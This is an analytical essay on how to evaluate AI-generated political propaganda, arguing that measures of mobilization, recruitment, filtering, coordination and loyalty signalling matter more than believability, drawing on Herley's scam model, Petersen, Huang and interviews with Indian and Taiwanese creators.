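# Measuring AI-generated propaganda by mobilization and recruitment rather than deception

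## What propaganda can achieve without being believed

Synthetic propaganda is text, images, audio or video made with generative AI to shape what a public thinks, feels or does. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) reports in its literature review that most earlier research on AI in elections dealt with voters' trust and with deceptive deepfakes, which are realistic fabrications of people or events. An obvious measure for such research is believability, the share of viewers who take the content for a true record of real events. A rival view holds that much synthetic propaganda works on people who know it is made up. On this view, it identifies receptive people, gives them something to rally around and changes what everyone else talks about. If that is right, it matters for misuse evaluations (tests of how much an AI model could help, or does help, someone do harm)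 and for every defence based on spotting fakes.

*How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever* (Rahmanan, 2026) describes an AI-generated ad that the Texas Republican Ken Paxton released against his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, before the November 2026 midterms. In the ad, an AI-generated Talarico sits at a desk rewriting the Book of Genesis. He adds six genders to the creation story and illustrates his new Bible with a portrait of himself in a crown.

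If a sample of viewers were asked whether the scene in the advertisement really happened, presumably almost all of them would say no, and a believability test would score the advertisement near zero. That score would not count the supporters who forwarded the video or gave money, the magazine that wrote about it, or Talarico's answer, which was to stress that he uses no AI in his own advertisements. Nor would it count viewers who know the scene is invented but may still come away with a wrong idea of what Talarico has said about the Bible.

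The advertisement may still not have helped Paxton. The political scientist Alexander Coppock told Rahmanan that, in experiments, a single political advertisement shifts vote choice by an average of 0.7 or 0.8 percentage points, and that the emotion it stirs up does not predict how well it changes minds. Rahmanan suggests that the advertisement may be useful for attracting donations or making a candidate briefly unavoidable. Testing this conjecture would require measures other than believability and vote choice.

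### Six effects of one campaign

A hypothetical campaign helps distinguish the possible effects. A group that wants to stop a reservoir that would flood a valley releases a cartoon labelled as AI-generated, in which the water minister is a cathedral-sized leech that drinks the valley dry.

**Deception** means causing someone to hold a false belief, here about what happened or who is speaking. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the deceiver must intend the false belief, and someone must actually come to hold it. The leech cartoon deceives nobody about events. But if the accounts that post it pose as farmers in the valley while a consultancy in the capital runs them, and residents take them for neighbours, the campaign has deceived residents about who is speaking, even though no one believes the cartoon. The definition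 does not require an untrue statement, so genuine footage chosen to suggest a falsehood can also deceive.

**Persuasion** is changing someone's attitude or opinion, with or without deception. For example, a commuter who had never thought about the reservoir might laugh at the leech and find a week later that she opposes the scheme.

**Mobilization** means getting people who already lean one way to act, for example by donating, protesting, voting or attacking. Suppose a farmer who already opposes a planned reservoir sees a propaganda cartoon about it and goes on his first march. His opinion hasn't changed, so attitude surveys taken before and after he saw the cartoon would show no effect.

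Experiments support treating persuasion and mobilization as different things. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI chatbots try to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. But the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Across conditions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first study and 0.18 in the second. Prompting the chatbot to supply facts about the issue changed opinions most and increased signing least, so a researcher who measured only attitudes would have picked the wrong chatbot for gathering signatures. The correlations rest on only fifteen and eight conditions, so they do not rule out a moderate relationship, and paid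 participants chatting with a bot may behave differently from people scrolling past a cartoon.

**Recruitment** is drawing a person into a lasting tie with a group or network. The farmer's march took one afternoon, but if he joins the organisers' chat group and is still answering its messages in the spring, the campaign has recruited him. Duration separates recruitment from mobilization and makes it far harder to observe than a click or a signature.

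**Agenda-setting** changes which subjects people pay attention to, rather than what they conclude about them. The local paper spends a week on whether the leech in the cartoon insults the minister's office, and the reservoir pushes school closures off the front page. This can happen even if every editorial condemns the cartoon. Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025), in *Slopaganda*, point out that propaganda can redirect attention without deceit, by amplifying true information. For example, the news site Breitbart had a tag for "Black Crime" and none for white crime. Every story under such a tag could be accurate, and the selection would still direct readers' attention to crime by Black people.

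**Filtering**, unlike the other effects, need not change anybody. A message filters when it puts off most people, so that those who respond are mostly receptive, meaning likely to take the step the propagandist wants if someone reaches them. Say 10,000 people hear from the campaign and 200 of them would be willing to chain themselves to a digger. A sober leaflet brings in 1,000 replies, 100 of them from the willing. The leech, which most people find childish or nasty, brings in 120 replies, 90 of them from the willing. Compared with the leaflet, the leech loses the organisers ten good prospects but spares them 870 conversations with people unwilling to act. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much time and effort each conversation takes, and on whether the organisers need a large turnout or a small team.

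### What "crude" can mean

People often call openly artificial propaganda crude, and the word runs together properties that vary independently.

Propaganda can be believed despite low production quality. In 2019 somebody slowed a real recording of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, to 75 per cent of its speed, so that she seemed drunk. According to Kennedy, in *Remember that 'drunk Pelosi' video?*, the intended right-wing audience took it as proof. Such simple edits are commonly called cheapfakes, the term Nieman Lab uses. Technical sophistication seems to add less credibility than one might expect. Barari, Lucas and Munger found in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025) that deepfakes were not uniquely deceptive compared with other kinds of fakes.

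Content is openly artificial when people can recognize it as made up, through a label, a cartoonish style or an impossible scene. Such content is not necessarily badly made. The Lego-style videos that taunted Donald Trump during the Iran war, discussed in New Lines Magazine's *Slopaganda Comes of Age*, have scene changes and a rap soundtrack.

Content can also be implausible even when it looks perfectly realistic. An AI-generated advertisement in the 2026 midterms shows a US Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11"; eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026) calls the video hyper-real. Its style does not reveal that it is fake, so a viewer who doubts it must do so because candidates do not behave like that. *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?* (Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber, 2025) treats the plausibility and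 extremity of a deepfake's message as variables in their own right.

These distinctions affect how to interpret a low believability score. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) describes AI videos spread by Spamouflage, an influence operation affiliated with China, as unconvincing. If those videos were meant to pass as real, they failed. The leech was not meant to, so although it would get roughly the same score, that score carries almost no information about whether it succeeded.

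### Two causal chains

In what can be called the belief chain, viewers accept the content as true, change their beliefs, and then change their behaviour. Klincewicz and colleagues build this chain into their definition of slopaganda, unwanted AI-generated content that people spread to manipulate beliefs for political ends. One mechanism they cite is the illusory truth effect, in which people tend to rate a statement as truer the more often they have encountered it.

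The response chain starts when people see the content. Receptive people respond, they find one another or act, and others react to them. During the 2024 presidential campaign, Trump posted an AI image showing Kamala Harris as a communist dictator at a rally in Chicago. Index on Censorship's *Memes the new frontier of American propaganda* (2025) reports that his supporters filled the replies with their own AI images of Harris in Soviet dress. They could join in without mistaking his image for a photograph. The episode reaches only the middle of the chain, where supporters respond in view of one another. It doesn't show whether any of them later did anything more demanding than posting a picture.

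Petersen, Osmundsen and Tooby offer a reason to expect this pattern in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Conflict and the Functions of Falsehood* (2020). A group in conflict has to focus its members on the same problem at the same time, and each member wants to know how many others are ready. They argue that information's potential to mobilize is what matters for this purpose, and that its truth is largely irrelevant. They present this as a set of hypotheses and do not claim firm evidence for it.

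The last link, where others react, can also work against the sender. In April 2026 Trump posted an AI image of himself as Jesus and deleted it after conservative Christians objected. New Lines Magazine concludes that his base had begun to take such images literally. That seems too quick, because a person can find a picture blasphemous without believing that it shows a real event.

The chains lead to different expectations.

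| | Belief chain | Response chain |
|---|---|---|
| More realism | Larger effect | Little difference, unless realism attracts notice; exaggeration may do better |
| A label saying the scene never happened | Removes much of the effect | Leaves most of it in place |
| People affected | Those who cannot or do not tell that the content is false | Those who already lean the sender's way, then opponents, journalists and officials who react to them |
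| A viewer who says "I knew it was fake" | The attempt failed on this viewer | The viewer may still donate, share or march |

The row on who is affected is the least useful for telling the chains apart. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Michigan Public (2024) that AI images of this type were unlikely to win over people not already aligned with Trump but might mobilize those with the most extreme views. He also worried about depictions of violence, even obviously fake ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found something similar in an exploratory analysis, where their chatbots changed attitudes mainly among people who did not yet support the petition and changed behaviour mainly among those who did. But partisans are also more willing than others to believe bad things about the other side, as the Pelosi video suggests. An effect found only among supporters therefore fits either account,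 unless the researcher also asked them what they thought was real.

Labels provide a sharper test, but only if they bear on whether the content is true. The European Union's AI Act requires those who deploy AI-generated or manipulated content to label it, but a notice that AI wrote a policy argument does not show whether the argument is sound. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tests whether such notices weaken or strengthen a message. Neither result would reveal much about invented events, where the belief chain depends on viewers not knowing that the scene is false. A propagandist who relies on the response chain may even welcome a label. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed influencers, political consultants and other creators in India who often made their use of AI obvious because this lowered their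 legal and reputational risk.

Real campaigns can rally supporters and deceive other people at the same time, sometimes with the same file. Interaksyon's *Slopaganda wars* describes "context collapse", in which a joke spreads beyond its intended audience and strangers take it seriously. Unlike the leech, a realistic parody of the minister is open to this. It can rally the campaign's supporters, who know it is a joke, and mislead a pensioner who receives it third-hand with the caption cut off.

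Some effects fit neither chain neatly. In the Media Diversity Institute's *Slopaganda Turns Stereotypes into Content*, Klincewicz says that nobody believes videos that are obviously fiction, and that they work through repetition and emotion, reinforcing associations viewers don't know they hold. If so, attitudes shift as they do in the belief chain, but nobody has to accept the scene as real. The commuter who turned against the reservoir may be an example.

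### A weak claim and a strong one

The weaker of two arguments against believability is that it is not enough as a measure, because two items with the same score can differ greatly in the donations, marches or headlines they produce. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) take this position in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, where they sort political deepfakes by tone as well as realism. They ask whether people believe a deepfake, but also who made it, what it is meant to do and how it might influence those who see it.

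In its strong form, the argument is that believability is the wrong measure, because a believability score would be useless or misleading for predicting mobilization and recruitment. The historian Daniel Immerwahr came close to this position in a 2023 essay for The New Yorker. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *How dangerous are deepfakes?* (2023), he argues that AI videos do not generally function as counterfeit evidence and have more in common with cartoons, especially smutty ones. He sees their harm as demagogic. He also argued that realistic videos that deceived people barely existed. That part of his case is dated now that convincing video is cheap to make, but his point about how the videos function does not depend on it.

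The strong form of the claim has counterexamples if it covers all synthetic propaganda. Daepp and colleagues, who themselves criticize the focus on deception, mention the fake image of a bombed Pentagon that set off a brief fall in the stock market in 2023. The image probably would not have done that if everyone had recognized it as fake. A defender can limit the claim to openly artificial content, but then it is true almost by definition, because every item scores close to zero for deception and the measure cannot rank them.

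There is still dispute over how much of the harm from synthetic propaganda comes from openly artificial material, and how much of that harm is uplift, meaning harm that would not have happened without AI. Cartoonists were drawing ministers as leeches long before AI could generate such images.

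## Theories of why an implausible message can work

A message that most people find ridiculous will put off some people who would have helped its sender. A propagandist might accept that loss because the message avoids wasting time on people who will never help, or because it gives existing supporters something to respond to together. The message might also display the sender's strength, or the loyalty of those who repeat it. Scholars developed these explanations for email fraud, ethnic riots, Chinese state media and conspiracy theories, and not all of the explanations apply equally well to synthetic propaganda.

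### Filtering

In a common email scam, a stranger asks for help moving a fortune out of Nigeria, then requests advance payments for a fortune that never arrives. Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), asked why the senders keep naming a country that so many people associate with fraud. Of the emails catalogued on one website, 51 per cent named Nigeria as the source of the money, and a further 34 per cent named some other West African country. The senders invent their stories, so they could easily name a country that arouses less suspicion, such as Switzerland.

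Herley's answer turns on what a reply costs the scammer. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence, sometimes with phone calls, and all that work is wasted if the other person backs out before paying. The scammer therefore needs an opening email that few people will answer unless they are likely to pay. The model has six quantities:

- N is the number of people who receive the email.
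- d is the share of them who are viable, meaning that they would pay in the end.
- tp, the true positive rate, is the share of viable people with whom the scammer enters into correspondence.
- fp, the false positive rate, is the share of everyone else with whom he does so.
- G is his net gain from a viable person.
- C is what he loses, in time and effort, on a person who never pays.

He corresponds with d·tp·N viable people and gains G from each. He also corresponds with (1−d)·fp·N other people and loses C on each. This gives

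expected return = (d·tp·G − (1−d)·fp·C)·N

If the scammer tones down the fabulous details, the true positive rate (tp) and the false positive rate (fp) both rise. The email then draws more replies from people who would end up paying, but also many more from people who would not. Herley accepts that a less outlandish email would almost certainly find more victims, but claims it would make less money.

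A recruiter faces the same calculation. Suppose an invented organisation can send a message to 1,000,000 people, of whom one in 1,000 (d = 0.001) would become an active member if a recruiter talked to them. That makes 1,000 receptive people to find. Each new member contributes work worth a net 100 hours (G = 100), and each conversation with an unsuitable person wastes two hours (C = 2). The organisation can send either a crude message, with tp = 0.2 and fp = 0.0005, or a polished one, with tp = 0.6 and fp = 0.05.

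| | Crude message | Polished message |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive people who respond | 200 | 600 |
| Other people who respond | about 500 | 49,950 |
| Receptive share of all responses | 29% | 1.2% |
| Return if a wasted conversation takes 2 hours | about 19,000 hours | −39,900 hours |
| Return if it takes 0.1 hours (6 minutes) | about 19,950 hours | about 55,000 hours |

If each wasted conversation takes two hours, the crude message yields a net gain of 200 × 100 − 499.5 × 2, or about 19,000 hours. The polished message brings in three times as many members but yields a net loss of 39,900 hours, because recruiters have to talk to nearly 50,000 people who will never join. If each wasted conversation takes six minutes, the polished message does better. The two messages do equally well when 20,000 − 499.5C = 60,000 − 49,950C, where C is the number of hours per wasted conversation. This gives a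 C of about 0.81, or 49 minutes.

The switching point depends heavily on how rare the receptive people are. In general it lies at

C = G × d × (difference in tp) ÷ ((1−d) × (difference in fp))

If one person in 100 were receptive, instead of one in 1,000, the polished message would remain the better choice until a wasted conversation took more than eight hours. If only one in 10,000 were receptive, the crude message would be better whenever a wasted conversation took more than five minutes. Under this model, fringe causes therefore have a reason to be crude, while popular causes have very little. Herley finds the same pattern for a scammer who can choose how selective to be. In one of his examples, the scammer profits most by pursuing 81.8 per cent of viable people when they make up a tenth of the population, but only 34 per cent when they make up a hundredth.

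All of this requires the crude message to put off unsuitable people much more than suitable ones. In the example, switching from polished to crude cuts responses from receptive people to a third and responses from everyone else to a hundredth. If it cut both to a third, the crude message would lose about 13,300 hours at C = 2, because it would attract the same mix of people in smaller numbers. In the fraud, the two rates clearly have reason to differ, since the gullibility that keeps someone reading about the stolen millions probably also makes it easier to get money out of him. It is less obvious that people who enjoy seeing the water minister drawn as a leech would chain themselves to a digger, since they may just like rude cartoons. An evaluator could try to estimate tp and fp for a real message, which would be more informative than asking how many people believed it.

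If all recipients of the Nigerian letter were surveyed, its average believability score would be close to zero, yet the letter makes money only by deceiving the few who reply. Herley's formula has no term for belief, so it applies equally whether respondents believe the message or know it is false. Filtering is therefore a good reason not to average believability over a whole audience, but it does not show that propaganda works without deception.

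#### Where the model fits

The model fits recruitment best, because somebody has to answer, vet and train each person who comes forward. It fits broadcasting badly. Herley sets aside the case where C is zero, which spam approaches, because a sender who loses nothing on the wrong people has little reason for restraint. When C = 0, fp drops out of the formula and the message with the higher tp always does better.

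Many political uses look more like spam than like the Nigerian fraud. A donation page can process a thousand visitors as easily as ten, so filtering is a poor explanation for Ken Paxton's advertisement about the Book of Genesis if its purpose was to raise money. If a campaign wants attention, indignant strangers may even help it by sharing the video to condemn it. In the model's terms, C would then be negative, and the sender would want to reach as many of the wrong people as possible. An outrageous message might then do very well by spreading widely rather than by putting people off.

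If AI reduces the staff time needed for follow-up conversations, recruiters on this model have less reason to use crude messages and more reason to use ones with wider appeal. The chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested raised petition signing without a human recruiter in the conversation. If a similar chatbot cut staff time per unsuitable respondent from two hours to six minutes, the organisation in the example above should drop the crude message and let the chatbot sort respondents.

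For an illegal group, an unsuitable recruit may be an informer, and using a chatbot does not make an informer any less dangerous. A small group may also run out of money before it finds a suitable recruit. Herley considers a scammer who stands to gain 1,000 times what an attempt costs and who, at the most profitable setting, succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. That scammer has a 36.8 per cent chance of finding nobody in his first 1,000 attempts, and may be bankrupt before he succeeds. Anyone on a tight budget therefore has to use a stricter filter than the one the formula gives.

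Opponents can also use this arithmetic. Volunteers known as scam-baiters lure fraudsters into long, pointless correspondence, and Herley suggests that defenders could add false prospects deliberately. About 9,500 fake respondents, each wasting two hours of the fraudster's time, would eliminate the return on the crude message. The tactic becomes much less effective once recruiters automate their side of the conversation.

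#### Whether scammers really filter

Herley counted which countries the emails named but had no data on which emails made money. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* treats this as perhaps the weakest point in his proposal and offers more mundane explanations. A Nigerian scammer who poses as a Romanian needs Romanian documents and bank accounts, and perhaps a Romanian accomplice he has little reason to trust. Newcomers learn the trade from friends and relatives and copy letters that worked before, which would also explain why so many emails name countries close to Nigeria. Inboxes may be full of emails from beginners who rarely succeed, while a few skilled scammers earn more with other stories.

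The same doubt applies to propaganda, since someone who posts a clumsy, implausible video may be filtering the audience or may be bad at making videos. Cognition and Culture proposes testing the fraud case by looking for scammers who are not Nigerian but pretend to be. The equivalent here would be a propagandist who could easily have made a believable video but chose to make an absurd one. Now that realistic video is easy to make, lack of skill is a less likely explanation, so a deliberate choice should be easier to spot. Such a choice still wouldn't prove filtering, because the propagandist might only want legal cover, like some of the Indian creators whom Daepp and colleagues interviewed.

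### Coordination

In Herley's model, each recipient decides whether to pay independently of the others. Marches, strikes and riots are different, because taking part is more dangerous and less useful when few others turn up.

Petersen and colleagues propose that conflict between groups has shaped people to spread information that mobilizes their own group against a rival, coordinates the group's attention, and signals commitment to fellow members. In an interview for Salon's *A terrifying new theory* (2021), Petersen distinguished a group's interests from its attention. Members may all dislike a rival already and agree that somebody should do something, but they still have to agree that now is the time. An exaggerated threat can help them do so because everyone notices it.

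The evolutionary part of the argument explains why listeners would tolerate exaggeration. An animal that raises its fur to look bigger is trying to fool a rival, and rivals evolve to discount the display, which limits how much the animal can exaggerate its size. Within a group preparing for a fight, speaker and listener both gain if the exaggeration mobilizes the group, so the listener is under much less pressure to see through it.

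Petersen and colleagues take their main illustration from *The Deadly Ethnic Riot*, Donald Horowitz's review of research on ethnic massacres. Horowitz found that rumours of atrocities by the other side circulate before the killing starts, and that the more gruesome the rumours are, the worse the massacre tends to be. Petersen and colleagues interpret the rumours as implicit proposals about how much violence the group should use, since the worst rumours should make people flee if they were only reports of danger. The pattern fits that interpretation, but it would also appear if intense hatred produced both the worst rumours and the worst massacres, and the rumours themselves had no effect. Petersen told Salon that the next step was to find out which of the chapter's hypotheses hold up.

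Petersen applied the idea to political leaders in a 2020 article subtitled *How Disinformation and Demagogues Coordinate Rather Than Manipulate*. He argues that a demagogue's followers are mostly people who were already disposed to conflict and who use the demagogue, and the rumours around him, to coordinate their attention. The usual account, by contrast, is that a demagogue talks peaceful people into aggression. Petersen's argument fits a broader claim in the chapter that it is hard to make people believe things they are not predisposed to believe.

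According to this theory, the best falsehoods for mobilization are bizarre but impossible to check, such as a claim about a crime committed in secret or far away. Petersen explained to Salon that a group needs its message to spread, and that a blatant falsehood invites contradiction. If everyone is looking at a chair and someone calls it a rock, people will object and the claim will go no further. A rumour, or a realistic AI-generated video of a secret meeting, therefore fits the theory much better than openly artificial propaganda such as the cartoon leech.

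There are two ways to reconcile the theory with the leech cartoon. Petersen and colleagues note that blatant falsehood may be less of an obstacle inside an established group, where few members would object. It may also matter that the cartoon makes no factual claim that someone could refute. It might therefore avoid contradiction as effectively as an uncheckable rumour does, though the chapter does not discuss cartoons.

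Petersen's later work poses a harder problem for the view that belief is irrelevant. Marie and Petersen (2022) suggest that conspiracy stories may serve their social functions best when people endorse them sincerely. Someone who believes the other side is poisoning wells has a reason to act immediately that someone sharing a joke does not. If Marie and Petersen are right, belief adds to mobilization even where it isn't necessary, and a believability score would carry some information about a message's ability to mobilize people.

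#### Preaching to the converted

People may agree with a cause for years and act only once they know that others will. This is the reply to an objection raised against all the theories that rely on receptive people, which is that propaganda presumably changes nothing if only those who already agree respond to it.

Suppose that 500 farmers in the threatened valley all oppose the reservoir. Each values a successful march at 1 and a failed one, where the police take a few names and the scheme goes ahead, at −4. If p is the chance that enough others come, marching is worthwhile when p is greater than 4 × (1 − p), which means when p is above 0.8. No farmer knows what his neighbours think, so each puts p at 0.5 and stays at home. Then the leech cartoon goes round the valley, and 300 farmers reply with jokes under their own names. Everyone can see the replies and can see that everyone else can see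 them. Each farmer's estimate of p rises to 0.9, and they march, even though the cartoon hasn't changed anyone's opinion of the reservoir or the minister.

The farmers acquire what game theorists call common knowledge, meaning that each knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. This depends on the public setting as well as the content. If the same cartoon had arrived in 500 sealed envelopes, each farmer would have learned nothing about the other 499. This complicates the common worry that AI will tailor propaganda to each person and deliver it in private conversation. Such messages might persuade people, but on their own they are badly suited to coordinating them, because no recipient can tell who else has received one.

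The reply answers the complaint only under three conditions. First, the farmers have to be uncertain about one another. If they had talked it over at market every week, the cartoon would have added little. Second, their action has to depend on how many people take part, which is true of a march but much less true of a donation or an attack by one person. Third, the visible response has to be large. If the cartoon had drawn only eleven replies, the farmers might have concluded that the cause was hopeless, and those who were wavering would have been harder to mobilize afterwards.

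The reply also doesn't explain why the message should be implausible. A church bell, an accurate newspaper report or a photograph of the surveyors' vans could each serve as the thing everybody has seen or heard. An absurd message has an advantage only if more people notice it and respond to it in public. Petersen and colleagues cite a study in which Vosoughi and colleagues found that false news travelled faster and farther than true news and tended to be more novel and emotional. But those stories were presented as fact, so the finding is weak evidence about material that everyone knows is made up.

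### Displays of strength

A public message can also keep people at home. Dictatorships often put out propaganda that hardly anyone finds convincing, and one explanation is that they do so to show that they can.

The blog post *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) follows the historian Paul Veyne in illustrating the idea with Trajan's Column in Rome. A frieze with 184 scenes of the emperor's conquest of Dacia winds up the thirty-metre shaft, but viewers can make out only the first two turns from the ground. The column was useless for informing Romans about the war, but anyone could see that the man who put it up commanded enormous resources.

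The post *Propaganda as Signaling* takes its title from an article by the political scientist Haifeng Huang about compulsory political education at a Chinese university. Only 8 per cent of the students he surveyed said they studied for the courses even somewhat actively. Students who remembered more of the material were no more satisfied with the government, but they were less willing to take part in dissent and more likely to think the government was strong. The post accepts the general idea that propaganda can signal strength, but doubts that the courses explain these results. Able students may simply be better at judging how strong the government is, with or without the lectures.

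An experiment deals with that problem better because participants are randomly assigned to see the propaganda or not. For *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), Huang recruited 598 people in China through a crowd-sourcing website and showed them one of three pieces of real state propaganda or none. The pieces were a gushing poem about President Xi Jinping's visit to state media offices; an editorial attacking Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had criticized the government; and a report that 95 per cent of overseas viewers were satisfied with a widely mocked New Year television gala. Huang then asked participants what they thought of the country and government, and how willing they were to join a "collective walk", a familiar code word for a protest.

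People who saw propaganda thought worse of the regime than people who saw nothing, but they were also less willing to protest, by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their overall attitudes, measured as the sum of five items each scored from 0 to 1, were 0.188 lower, and they were more interested in moving abroad. The most telling case is the gala report, which had no clear effect on attitudes but reduced willingness to protest by 0.059, although that result is only marginally significant in a sample this small. A researcher who measured only whether the propaganda was convincing would have concluded that it failed or backfired.

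The experiment shows that propaganda can change what people are prepared to do without improving their opinions, but it is weaker evidence about why. None of the five attitude questions asked how strong participants thought the state was. Someone who has just read a furious editorial about a government critic might also answer a survey more cautiously. Huang mentions that propaganda might also remind people that other citizens, too, know the state is powerful. In that case, the experiment shows the farmers' problem from the other side, with would-be protesters lowering their estimate of how many others will come.

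Such a display works only if a weak sender cannot imitate it. Huang expects the deterrent to last only while the state's real power keeps up with its propaganda, and warns that the damage to the state's legitimacy may outlast the fear. Even a strong state's slogans may also help protesters. *Twisted Tongue* (2025) proposes that during crises and sudden changes of policy, heavy-handed slogans can give cover to "rightful resistance", in which protesters quote the central government's own words against local officials.

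An army of sculptors was evidence of power because few people could afford one. An absurd video is not, because anyone can make one in a minute with generative AI. Distribution is still difficult, since few people can put a video on every channel at seven o'clock or make officials applaud it. The theory may therefore still apply to a government that floods its own media with AI images, but it gives a fringe group no reason to think that an implausible video will make the group look strong.

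### Badges of loyalty

In *Signalling, commitment, and strategic absurdities*, the philosopher Dan Williams develops the hypothesis that holding beliefs outsiders find absurd signals commitment to a group, which is why groups embrace them. Accepting a claim that makes outsiders think less of you is better evidence of whose side you are on than accepting an obvious truth, which anybody might do.

The signal has to harm uncommitted people more than it benefits them. Suppose that sharing the leech picture under one's own name causes 5 units of embarrassment at work. A committed opponent of the reservoir gains 8 from being trusted by the campaign, while someone who wants an easy social life gains 3. Only the committed person shares it, so the organisers can tell who is committed. If the embarrassment falls to 2, both people share it and the organisers can't tell them apart. That can happen when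 everyone uses anonymous accounts, or when such pictures become so common that nobody minds them. If AI produces large numbers of absurd messages, each one could therefore become less useful as proof of loyalty, and people who want to prove theirs could turn to something more offensive.

Williams writes about beliefs, but sharing a picture is an action. He discusses this gap in an interview for Hear This Idea, *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling*. One objection to his view is that people could pretend to hold the useful belief and keep their real opinions to themselves. He replies that keeping up a pretence is hard, so sincere belief is often easier, but he grants that statements nobody means can also be signals. In one American poll, 62 per cent of Democrats said they would rather see a meteor destroy all human life than see Donald Trump re-elected, and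 hardly any of them can have meant it. His concession that insincere statements can be signals allows the theory to cover openly artificial propaganda, where the signal is the act of sharing.

This theory also raises a doubt about mobilization, because Williams expects beliefs that serve as badges to have oddly little connection with the rest of a person's behaviour. His example is Pizzagate, the conspiracy theory that senior Democrats were running a child-trafficking ring from a pizzeria in Washington. Tens of thousands of people endorsed it. According to Hear This Idea, only one of them seems to have called the police or gone to look, and most did no more than leave the restaurant a one-star review. If people share an absurd image mainly to show loyalty, it may be shared widely without leading them to do anything else, though even one person who acts on a story can do a lot of harm.

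Experiments suggest that costly signals sort people by commitment but do not make them more committed. In four studies with 1,440 Americans, Lang and colleagues (2023) used a game in which groups competed for resources and each member could contribute to the group or hold back. When participants could choose whether to send a costly signal, those who sent it were more cooperative, and groups made up of signallers would have won most of the contests. These effects did not appear when the researchers assigned people to send the signal. A badge of loyalty therefore works much like a filter, except that fellow members can see it as well as the organiser. It could make a movement more effective by bringing committed people together, even if the propaganda made no one more committed.

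### Telling the explanations apart

When supporters act after seeing a crude message, nearly all of these theories could explain it. To tell the theories apart, a researcher would have to change the circumstances and see whether the response changed too. The campaign against the reservoir might, for example, agree to take part in an experiment.

To test whether the leech message works as a filter, the campaign sends it to some people and a sober leaflet to others, privately and at random, and then offers everyone who replies the same demanding task. If the message is a filter, fewer people will reply to it than to the leaflet, but a larger share of those who reply will complete the task. The total number who complete it should be no higher than for the leaflet. If the total is higher and the campaign followed up every reply, the message has done more than filter people.

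To test the coordination theory, researchers send everyone the leech picture and tell half of them that hundreds of their neighbours have responded. Each person's own decision stays secret. Filtering can't explain a difference between the halves because both get the same message, and loyalty can't explain it because nobody can see who responds. In a test of the loyalty theory, nobody learns how others have responded, but half are told that the campaign's members will see whether they share the picture under their own names. If the loyalty theory is right, the people in that half whose standing in the group is least secure should share the picture most, and members should trust them more for sharing it if outsiders find it disgraceful.

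Testing a display of strength requires a different sender, so suppose the ministry replies with a ludicrous video of the minister bringing rain to the desert. Some opponents of the reservoir learn that the ministry ordered every broadcaster to show it, and others learn that an intern made it over lunch. If the video works as a show of strength, only the opponents who heard about the order should become less willing to march, and their opinion of the minister should not improve. In every version of the experiment, the researcher would also have to ask people what they thought was real. Otherwise, an effect among a handful of respondents could come from a few people who believed the message, as with the Nigerian letter.

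## What is actually being made: inventories and interviews

An absurd message could in theory filter an audience or give supporters something to rally around. That possibility would matter less if propagandists mostly used AI to fake evidence. To find out what propagandists make with AI, researchers have interviewed people who produce or monitor AI propaganda, or collected examples and sorted them.

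### What creators told interviewers

Daepp and colleagues held 55 interviews with 72 people, totaling 64 hours. During a month in Taiwan around the January 2024 election, they spoke to 35 people, mostly fact-checkers, journalists, researchers and officials who track propaganda. In June 2024, as India's election ended, they interviewed 37 people there, this time including influencers, political consultants and advertisers who made content themselves.

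The people tracking propaganda in both places had expected AI to produce mainly fake evidence against candidates but had seen fairly little of it. Nilesh Christopher, a technology reporter, said that people in India used deepfakes only for voter outreach and political memes. The researchers sorted the AI portrayals of politicians they heard about by whether the creator made the use of AI obvious and whether the portrayal was flattering.

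| | AI use obvious | AI use hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Promotional** | "Soft fake": a clone of a candidate's voice sings a song | "Auth fake": a candidate authorizes an AI dub of a speech into other languages |
| **Derogatory** | "Deep roast": two opposition leaders' faces appear in a Bollywood scene about failure | "Deepfake": someone alters a speech to add controversial statements |

Only the last of these matches what most people fear from deepfakes. An auth fake can still mislead, since a voter may believe the candidate speaks her language.

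Three further uses are not in the table because they need not portray a candidate. In "AIPasta", a campaign has AI reword one message many times so that the posts look independent. An Indian influencer explained that fact-checkers notice a sponsored campaign when all its captions read alike. In "precision propaganda", creators tailor a message to a narrow audience, for example by matching a video to viewers' caste and occupation. "AI slop" is low-quality or absurd material, such as videos from Taiwan that swap human and robot farmers.

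Daepp and colleagues conclude that deception was neither the main motive for using AI nor the main way it had an effect, but that depends on what counts as deception. AIPasta misleads people about how many others hold an opinion, even if every sentence in it is true. The researchers call this distortion and treat it as a separate aim. Distortion worried people in Taiwan more than faked events did, and Audrey Tang, then digital minister, complained that propaganda was crowding out other discussion. Much of this distortion would count as deception if the definition included false beliefs about who is speaking.

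The Indian creators had practical reasons for making AI use obvious. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs a synthetic media company, stopped taking work for a time after a deepfake of a Bollywood actress caused a national outcry. He later put a visible watermark on his videos. Balram Vishwakarma, whose popular Instagram page had led to a career in marketing, said that nobody in his small industry would hire him again if they caught him doing something shady. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav deliberately made an image of a candidate "more cartoony". He thought openness did no harm, because people who understood the story did not care whether the picture was real. He may be right, but he was relying on his experience and had not tested the idea.

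Daepp and colleagues apply Herley's filtering argument to scam advertisements, not to propaganda. The creators' own reasons for being open about using AI apply only to people with something to lose. An anonymous troll group has no career to protect, and a content farm abroad has little to fear from Indian defamation law. Such groups are also the least likely to grant an interview.

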